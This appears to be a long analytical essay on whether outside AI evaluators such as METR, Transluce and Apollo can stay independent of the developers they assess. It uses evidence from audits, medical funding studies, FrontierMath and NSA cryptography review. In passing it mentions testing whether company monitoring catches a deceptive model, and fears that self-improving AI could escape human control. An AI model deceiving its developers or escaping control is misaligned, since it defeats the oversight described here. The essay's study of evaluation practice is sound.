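Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem and can describe it harshly or softly. It hopes to take part in n later rounds of testing, each worth V to it. If it reports harshly, it has a probability q of losing each round but gains credibility worth C. The expected loss is q × n × V, and the evaluator softens the report if that exceeds C.

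These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let q = 0.3, n = 5, V = 10 and C = 12. The expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × 10 = 15, which is more than 12, so the evaluator softens its report. If q = 0, the expected loss is 0, so the evaluator publishes the harsh version and gains 12.

With the other numbers unchanged, the evaluator expects to gain by softening the report whenever q is above 12 ÷ 50, or 0.24. The evaluator therefore only has to believe there is about a one-in-four chance of being punished, even if the company has no intention of punishing anyone. The result is the same whether the company would decide on each round separately or drop the evaluator completely, because the expected loss is equal.

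The number of later rounds matters as much as the risk. With only one later round, the expected loss falls to 3, well below the benefit of reporting honestly. OpenAI and Transluce both talk about building a longer relationship with deeper access, which would raise both n and V. Deeper access helps an evaluator find problems, but it also gives the evaluator more to lose by reporting them.

The model leaves out many factors. Evaluators may value honesty for its own sake, which would make C larger. A company may also want a tough evaluator, because customers and regulators trust praise from a lenient one less. In that case, q could be close to zero.

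METR's dealings with Anthropic give some idea of how large q is in practice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and crude answer options, and had counted one missing response as a negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR published a second review to cover Anthropic's expected corrections, but recommended that readers use the original.

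After METR had disagreed with it, Anthropic still shared a private version of its next risk report and a lot of other confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR disagreed with the company again. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

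This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access. It is weaker evidence about other evaluators, because METR is well known and Anthropic would have had to explain dropping it. METR also agreed both times with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. In May it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, to reach that view, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called one of its models dangerous.

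Readers also have few ways to check whether METR softened anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. An evaluator who depends on the company could unknowingly lean towards an interpretation more favorable to it, and readers couldn't tell.

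### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that dependence changes reports comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996 the state's pollution regulator used private auditors to check factories' emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors took readings three times a year and sent the regulator an annual report. A bad report could be expensive for the factory. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants for some period in the year before the experiment. It adds that the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed beforehand that the audits were unreliable.

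In 2013 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published the results of a two-year trial of a different system. They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other inspectors went back to the plant and rechecked a random sample of the readings.
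- In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The remaining plants carried on as before. Their auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher, and 29% of the audits wrongly reported that emissions were legal. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. J-PAL puts the average gain in accuracy at 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). By the end of the trial, reports under the new rules were statistically indistinguishable from the truth. The plants under those rules also started to pollute less, and the regulator changed its audit scheme in response in 2015.

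Many of the same audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more accurately under the new one. They skewed their figures only for factories that could replace them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the model above, random assignment reduced q to zero.

The plants under the new rules got a new way of choosing auditors, a new source of payment and regular rechecks all at once, with the bonus added later. The researchers also measured the separate effects of two parts of this package, as J-PAL notes, but no plant kept choosing its own auditor while the central pool paid the fee. Some AI evaluators have changed only the payment. METR and Transluce take no money from developers, but a developer still decides whether to give them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*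 objects that AI safety claims in general depend on tests by the company itself or by outsiders it has selected. The Gujarat results offer little support for the idea that evaluators are independent when the company doesn't pay them but can still replace them.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, whereas AI evaluators publish under their own names to readers looking for signs of leniency, so the evaluators have more credibility to gain or lose. The trial also depended on inspectors being able to remeasure a chimney's emissions. There is no equivalent measurement of whether training gave a model a reason to deceive its developers, and two honest evaluators might disagree about it.

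Bias among AI evaluators would be harder to detect. The researchers could see that factory readings clustered just below the limit because they had data from hundreds of factories and the limit was a number. There have been only a few embedded assessments of AI companies, and their conclusions are mostly in words.

### Industry ties in drug and social media research

Medicine has been studying its own conflicts of interest for much longer. Lundh and colleagues wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding, and found that the sponsored studies were more likely to favour the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same pattern in tobacco research, where scientists funded by tobacco companies were less likely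 to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

This kind of comparison does not prove that money changed anyone's findings, because sponsors were not assigned at random. A manufacturer may pay for trials of its most promising drugs, compare a drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. The pattern is still a reason for caution, since it can appear even when every scientist involved is honest.

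For AI, drug trials are most relevant to assessments that the developer pays for, such as Faculty's work for Anthropic. They are less directly relevant to METR, which takes no fee. Comparing paid and unpaid evaluations of the same models would be a closer test of whether paid evaluations are more favorable. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be hard with so few evaluations.

Social media research is closer to AI research in one respect, because the companies control the data as well as some of the funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The team searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period each journal treats as relevant, which is three to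 five years.

| What they looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles whose authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Articles in which a reader could find any tie to the industry | 20% |
| Articles with at least one tie that the authors should have disclosed | 49% |
| Articles declaring no competing interests that had such a tie | 42% of 227 |
| Individual authors with at least one such tie | 21% |

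A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry's support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Of the 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34% also had industry ties, and none of the published papers mentioned an editor's tie.

In the headline figure, an article counts as tied if any of its authors has a tie, and having once written a paper with a Meta employee is enough. Papers with many authors are therefore more likely to qualify, which helps explain how half the articles can have ties when only a fifth of the authors do. But the figure may also be too low, because the search missed a lot of funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

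Ties were also unusually frequent in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This would suit companies that prefer to discuss their users' behaviour rather than their own products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause. Companies may have changed what scientists chose to study, or picked scientists who already studied those subjects. The researchers also did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies than independent papers on the same subject.

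The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI evaluator would soften a report, but it shows that voluntary disclosure worked badly among respected academics, even at journals with written rules.

### How independent is the AI Evaluator Forum?

In late 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman criticized AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist of minimum conditions for independent testing. He complains that almost all of its 39 references are about AI, and that it ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. The checklist is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, he notes, manages with a policy of about one page. He also gives examples of ties that the checklist failed to catch or does not forbid.

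| His objection | What AEF-1 asks for | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent jobs | Whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor | A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR is credited on METR's May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI |
| It misses past consulting | The same question | A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to that model's official safety document |
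| It misses job talks | The same question | One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there |
| It allows control by a competitor | No control by the company under evaluation, and disclosure of a competitor's stake | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI |
| It lets donors keep their stakes secret | Nothing specific, according to Bak-Coleman | METR names many of its donors but does not list their shareholdings |

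Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment. *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months. Evaluators also seem to know that considering only current ties is not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared a month after AEF-1, calls for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors in either direction. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though they did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. METR (2025) says its staff had also contributed to AEF-1.

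METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, so the checklist did not record the conflict raised by the job talks. But METR disclosed the talks in the same assessment, which is how Bak-Coleman learned about them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts, which would seem to cover job talks.

A general duty of this kind depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and the social media study gives little reason to expect that they will. In that study, scientists had declared no competing interests on 227 papers, but 42% of those papers involved ties that the journals' rules covered. Evaluators would be less likely to overlook a specific question about the past few years and pending offers, and answering it would take almost no effort.

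Disclosing a conflict of interest also does not remove it. The test in METR's policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many reasonable people would trust an assessment somewhat less if one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. How much less depends on the evaluator's role, for example whether they collected data or judged whether a risk was acceptable.

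Goodfire is a weaker example of an assessor going easy on OpenAI, because a stake held by Anthropic would give it a reason to be hard on OpenAI, or to let Anthropic learn OpenAI's secrets. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or whether Anthropic still holds the shares. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, so both companies have had an interest in it.

Bak-Coleman did identify a real gap in AEF-1's rule on control, and the AI Evaluator Forum had partly addressed it. Its open letter of September 2026 says that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, or have other significant commercial business with them. That wording covers both the company under evaluation and its competitors. Whether it covers an investment like Anthropic's would depend on the size of the stake.

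#### Donors, fees and free tokens

Evaluators disagree about which kind of money is safest. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run the companies' models without paying. METR does not count these as funding, but they are worth money, and a company could stop supplying them.

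Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company does not take part in assessing it.

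Charging a company a proper fee makes the relationship easy to see and reduces the evaluator's need for donors. But it also makes the company a customer, whose next contract is part of V in the model. METR avoids this but depends on donors, some of whom may own shares in AI companies. Those shares could influence an evaluator's findings only if the evaluator knew about them and believed the donor cared more about them than about an honest report. That is possible, but a company's influence is more direct, because it can refuse to invite the evaluator back. METR also has many donors, which makes it harder for any one of them to apply pressure.

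Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that he objects to the structure as a whole and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had the same connections to the oil industry. It is a fair question, and most readers would probably want to know about the connections before deciding.

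He refers to "clearly captured evaluations", but he documents ties and weak rules and does not identify a finding that an evaluator softened. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, that would not establish capture. METR's review in May is also hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators simply serve the companies. Even without proof of capture, though, a researcher asked to join one of these assessments could have reason to hesitate, because outsiders could not tell a softened report from an honest one.

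### Can evaluators avoid ties altogether?

Defenders of these ties usually argue that few people without them could do the work. Testing whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model requires knowing how such systems work, and hardly anyone learns that outside an AI company or a specialist evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the field's most urgent problems. It suggests that organisations that lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia.

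The social media research supports this defence to some extent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with three or more papers in the leading journals were likely to have industry ties, and those with six or more almost always did. The critics disclosed some connections of their own. One was named on a $50,000 grant from Meta in 2018, though he received none of the money, and his research centre has had funding from Microsoft. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say they do not want an absolute firewall between industry and universities, because collaboration gives researchers data they could not otherwise get.

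A shortage of experts is a good reason to hire people who used to work at OpenAI, but it doesn't justify leaving their old jobs off a checklist, letting someone negotiate a salary with the company while helping to judge it, or keeping a donor's shareholdings private. The companies are also partly responsible for the shortage, since outsiders can't learn to examine internal systems they have never been allowed to see.

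When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman notes that the rule also covers ties to a competitor. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how the company's monitoring works and leave the verdict to colleagues who had never worked there. An organisation with dozens of staff could manage this, but a group of five might have nobody left to write the verdict.

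## Why can cooperation harm a researcher's reputation?

Working with an AI developer can damage a researcher's reputation even if she reports on it honestly. Readers may trust her findings less because the company paid her or gave her access. The company may also use her good name to look safer than it is. Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses the appearance of safety work to improve its image without reducing the risk.

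These two worries partly conflict. If everyone distrusted researchers who worked with a developer, the developer would gain nothing from using their names. A researcher can suffer both harms only if audiences react differently. For example, other scientists might discount her report while investors and legislators notice only that a respected outsider took part. This is quite possible, because specialists are more likely to read funding disclosures.

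### Do readers trust company-funded research less?

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known experiment on this. Of the 503 internists (specialists in adult medicine) approached, 269 took part. They read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each trial was of high, medium or low quality, depending on factors such as its size, how long it followed patients and how many dropped out. The summary named the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or it named no funder. That made 27 versions (Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

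The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even if the trial was large and well designed. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH, more than in trials that didn't name a funder.

If readers of AI evaluations react the same way, careful work cannot fully restore the trust an evaluator loses by taking a developer's money. The result for the NIH also suggests that public funding would add to an evaluator's credibility.

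Medical experts disagreed about whether the doctors had made a mistake. Kesselheim and his co-authors thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder, and *Believe the data*, the editorial published alongside the study, deplored the doctors' suspicion. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), on the New England Journal of Medicine's blog, took the doctors' side. Company-sponsored studies favour the company's product more often than other studies do, so it seems reasonable to trust them somewhat less. This is unfair to careful researchers, but a reader who has only a summary cannot easily tell who was careful.

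The doctors in the 2012 experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so they may have been more suspicious than they would be at work. Two other randomised trials found less suspicion. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and the funding label did not affect how reliable or relevant they thought it was. The researchers found this striking because it did not match the psychiatrists' attitudes towards the drug industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. The loss of trust is therefore less certain than the 2012 experiment alone suggests, and nobody appears to have run a similar test with reports on AI.

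### FrontierMath: finding out late

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems meant to be very hard for AI. Epoch kept the problems private. According to a news article that month, it did so to stop AI companies from training their models on them.

OpenAI could already see most of the problems in Epoch's math benchmark, because it had commissioned and paid for them. Epoch first acknowledged the company's support in a version of its paper dated 20 December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

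An Epoch contractor known as Meemi then wrote *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems, and according to the post, they did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. Most had thought that only Epoch would use their work. AINews reported that Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part. Hong's account is second-hand and covers at most a tenth of the contributors, but it suggests that some might have refused if they had known the terms.

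Meemi's main complaint was that people should know, before they agree to do work, whether it might help make AI more capable. A mathematician who worries about AI might gladly help measure its capabilities but not want to write problems for OpenAI.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. OpenAI's terms explain why the public did not know, but Epoch was responsible for not telling its own contributors.

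The same document set out who controlled the problems:

- OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned.
- It had the questions and solutions for 250 of them. For the other 50, it would receive only the questions.
- Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

Epoch meant to use the 50 withheld solutions to check OpenAI's scores independently. Besiroglu had described this set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but OpenAI would see the questions. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published the clarification, weeks after o3's score had become famous.

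Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had trained on them, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". The critics did not show that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but the score looked doubtful because they had no way to check.

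Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information about its benchmarks. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. It continued working with OpenAI, which had already commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch defended the partnership by saying that a benchmark of this size is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders.

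That defence is reasonable, and Epoch would probably have faced much milder criticism if it had named OpenAI at the start. The secrecy made an ordinary commission look like a cover-up. It also hurt the mathematicians, who hadn't agreed to it, since their own non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems. A researcher who joins somebody else's project should therefore ask who is paying for it and who will own the results, even if she never deals with the developer.

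### Lending a company credit it has not earned

An evaluator can improve a developer's image without saying anything false. METR ran informal trial evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI early on, and some people took it for an auditor. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". A company can benefit from such a misunderstanding without starting it, because readers who see a respected name next to a product tend to assume that somebody has checked it.

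Safety-washing is hard to prove. A critic would have to show that working with outside researchers improved the company's image but not its conduct, and only the company knows what it would have done without them. A favourable report is not safety-washing if the company deserves it. The risk is greatest when the evaluator has seen little and the company publicizes her visit heavily.

#### Google's money after Timnit Gebru's departure

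Most of the public refusals on these grounds came before the current arguments about evaluators. Luke Stark, who studies the social and ethical effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied to Google for a research award in November 2020. He said he applied because Google seemed to be building a very strong team on AI ethics. Soon afterwards Timnit Gebru, who co-led that team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google later fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct.

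In March 2021 Google offered Stark $60,000 to study how companies use AI to detect emotions. He turned it down "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ. He told Google he might work with it again once its leaders had addressed the harm they had caused.

Stark said he turned down Google's money out of solidarity, not concern about safety-washing, but the two reasons are closely related in his case. The ethics team had attracted him to Google. If he had taken the money after Google dismissed the team's leaders, he would have helped the company keep the reputation they had given it.

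Others reacted similarly. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could not in good conscience take more from a company that treated its employees like this. He works on data storage, so the anger extended beyond people who study AI ethics. Two academics announced that they would not attend an invitation-only robotics event. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, to which Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the disputed paper, halted its sponsorship agreement with Google, which had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. Gebru had co-founded the conference, but an organiser said she had no part in the decision.

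Google said it had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to refuse one. Open refusal was evidently very rare, though Google's count leaves out people like Chidambaram who decide not to ask for funding again. Larger conferences did not follow, and the president of the International Conference on Machine Learning said the conference was still open to Google's sponsorship for 2021.

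The dispute also led some outside researchers to say they would read Google's own papers "with more skepticism". When an employee asked Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, about this, he replied that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work. Academics who took Google's money that spring could reasonably have worried that some of this scepticism would extend to them.

#### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

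The digital-rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI because it hoped to help write policies and set good practice. The Partnership brings technology companies together with campaigners and academics. Access Now's *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* warned that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to accompany them.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said that it had learned from its peers but that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It also said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Ben Green singled out this remark on Twitter when he praised the group for recognising "the power in resigning". According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), Access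 Now had also concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support a ban on facial recognition, and wanted to put its effort where it would achieve more.

If the Partnership did not influence the companies, they were getting credit for listening to civil society without having to act on it. The evidence that it had no influence is one member's judgement after a year. A ban on facial recognition was also a lot to ask of an organisation with technology companies among its members, and its failure to support one does not mean that it achieved nothing else.

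### The departures and protests of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of moving too fast. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in the company to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon said. Giving up the equity makes it hard to argue that he spoke out for money, though it doesn't show that he is right.

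A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, appealed in the newsletter Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio (2026) told them to leave the frontier companies if they truly put safety first. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a safety researcher may do excellent work that mostly helps her employer release a more powerful model.

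Bengio said he had played down the dangers for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it and similar groups lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His argument may still be right, but researchers elsewhere may find it harder to quit if they have no comparable job to go to.

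Two other researchers had already left AI companies for METR: Joe Benton, who headed a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. They planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He doubted that governments would restrain the companies while outsiders could not see what they were doing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. METR can do much of this checking only if the companies give it access. Benton therefore left a developer to cooperate with developers on different terms. Researchers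 who agree with Bengio's case against joining a company can still accept an access agreement with one.

#### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a signed attack on the company's reputation. The statement says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for regulation that serves its own interests, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

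Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the campaign, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarised the three charges behind it:

- Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, but presents such systems to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for handling dangerous models, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
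- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the following evening, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. Some were accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible and presumably do not object to Anthropic's speed. The signatories shared a dislike of the contrast between what Anthropic says and does, and of the power it might gain. The list is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has a reputation for hypocrisy than of a shared technical judgement that its models are dangerous.

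Benton's account complicates the charge about branding. He wrote that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic were terrified by the risks of what they were building, and he clearly believed them. But a company can profit from its staff's worries just as easily whether or not they are sincere, so the staff's sincerity doesn't settle whether the company deserves its image.

The statement increased the reputational risk for the METR staff who had begun working at Anthropic a month earlier, even though it did not mention outside evaluators or call for anyone to stop working with the company. Critics who think Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to promote itself may see respected evaluators working in its offices as part of that promotion.

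### Does refusing payment solve the problem?

Some evaluators, including METR and Transluce, try to protect their reputations by taking no money from developers. Beth Barnes of METR explained that METR therefore has to use money from other sources to compete with developers' salaries, since it needs people who understand the latest safety research and most of them could work for developers.

METR can do this because donors support it generously. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. A university group or a new nonprofit could adopt the same policy but might then lack the money to hire anyone.

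Developers still give both evaluators free computing, and whether that counts as payment depends on how the evaluator uses it. METR gets tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. Free tokens for testing a company's own model don't enrich the evaluator, and paying for them would mean giving money to the company it is testing. But METR says it uses the access and tokens it gets from companies for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Tokens that METR spends on its other research or on writing its own software save it money, so they are much more like a donation. To judge how much this matters, a reader would need to know what the tokens were worth and how METR divided them among these uses.

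Access to unreleased models and internal records is a different sort of benefit because an evaluator can get it only from the developer. It leads to reports that nobody else can write, which bring attention, donors and recruits. With $71 million, METR could probably pay for many tokens, but it would still need Anthropic's permission for this access. Access is therefore worth more to a well-funded evaluator than a fee, and no evaluator can do this work without it.

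A no-payment policy probably increases readers' trust, since the doctors in the 2012 experiment were reacting to a label that named the funder. It doesn't prevent safety-washing and may make it more effective, because the public has more confidence in an unpaid evaluator and her involvement therefore does more for the company's image. An evaluator worried about this needs some control over how the company describes her work, or at least the freedom to correct its description in public.

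### The reputational case for cooperating

A researcher who refuses to cooperate also loses access and influence. Bengio admitted that people inside the frontier companies have "vastly more information and resources" for doing good than the public does. Outside evaluators have some of this advantage, since they see more than the public but less than staff. How much influence they lose by refusing depends on whether the company was listening to them. Access Now concluded that its participation had little effect, so it gave up little by leaving. An evaluator whose last report led a company to repair its monitoring would give up much more.

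Cooperation can also improve a researcher's reputation if she uses it to publish criticism. Readers suspect an evaluator of flattering the company that gave her access, so they have less reason to doubt her when she criticizes it. The Dutch experiment offers some support for this. The psychiatrists judged the invented drug trial more critically when it reported a positive outcome, regardless of who had paid for it. If readers of AI reports do the same, an evaluator who finds fault with a model will face less suspicion than one who clears it.

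Having seen the evidence also makes a researcher's criticism harder to dismiss. After reading confidential material from Anthropic, METR wrote in November that the company's models might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. An outsider could have made the same claim from public information, but Anthropic could have replied that she did not have the facts. The statement signed that month was far blunter than METR's assessment, but its three charges concerned Anthropic's policies, lobbying and pitch to investors. It offered no new evidence about how Anthropic's models behave, which is very hard to get without the company's cooperation.

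## Why do researchers refuse to work with governments?

Researchers turn down governments as well as AI companies. Those who distrust the companies could test models for a government instead, since governments don't sell them, and the doctors in the 2012 experiment trusted drug trials most when a public agency had paid for them. But some researchers expect officials to keep their findings secret. Others object to what the government will do with the work, fear that politicians will punish them, or doubt that they can influence the outcome. The best-documented refusals come from cryptography, physics and privacy campaigning, and most of them are at least ten years old.

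### Secrecy: the NSA and academic cryptographers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. In the late 1970s, university researchers made several major advances in cryptography, the science of codes, and the NSA began to worry about what they might publish. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records the dispute and the compromise that followed.

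In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He gave only his home address and warned that presenting cryptography papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

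George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received a more official threat. His university had applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to tell nobody about it except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and did not tell him how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. After protests, the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

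The government also influenced research through grants. In 1980 the NSA reviewed two grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation. The NSA objected that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they talk to the agency about funding instead. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them.

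The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, found that this condition conflicted with its policy. It negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It evidently did not mind the agency reading them but objected to a contract that could delay publication.

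#### A voluntary scheme and one dissenter

A group of nine, including academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, then tried to settle the matter. They considered making review compulsory but decided against it, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance. They recommended a trial of a voluntary scheme:

1. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
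2. The NSA would return it promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, explaining them "to the extent feasible".
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. Authors and publishers could ignore the NSA's advice, or decline to take part at all.

Everyone in the group accepted this except Davida, who wrote a minority report against any restraints. He argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. An academic who joined such a group to soften the rules could therefore end up helping to justify them.

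In the scheme's first year or so, the NSA reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two, and both authors reached an agreement with it. This mild start is some evidence against Davida, although the figures leave out anyone who chose not to submit a paper. The NSA still disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, and worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might slip through. These complaints fit Davida's prediction that the agency would want more control, but Wallerstein does not report any move to make review compulsory.

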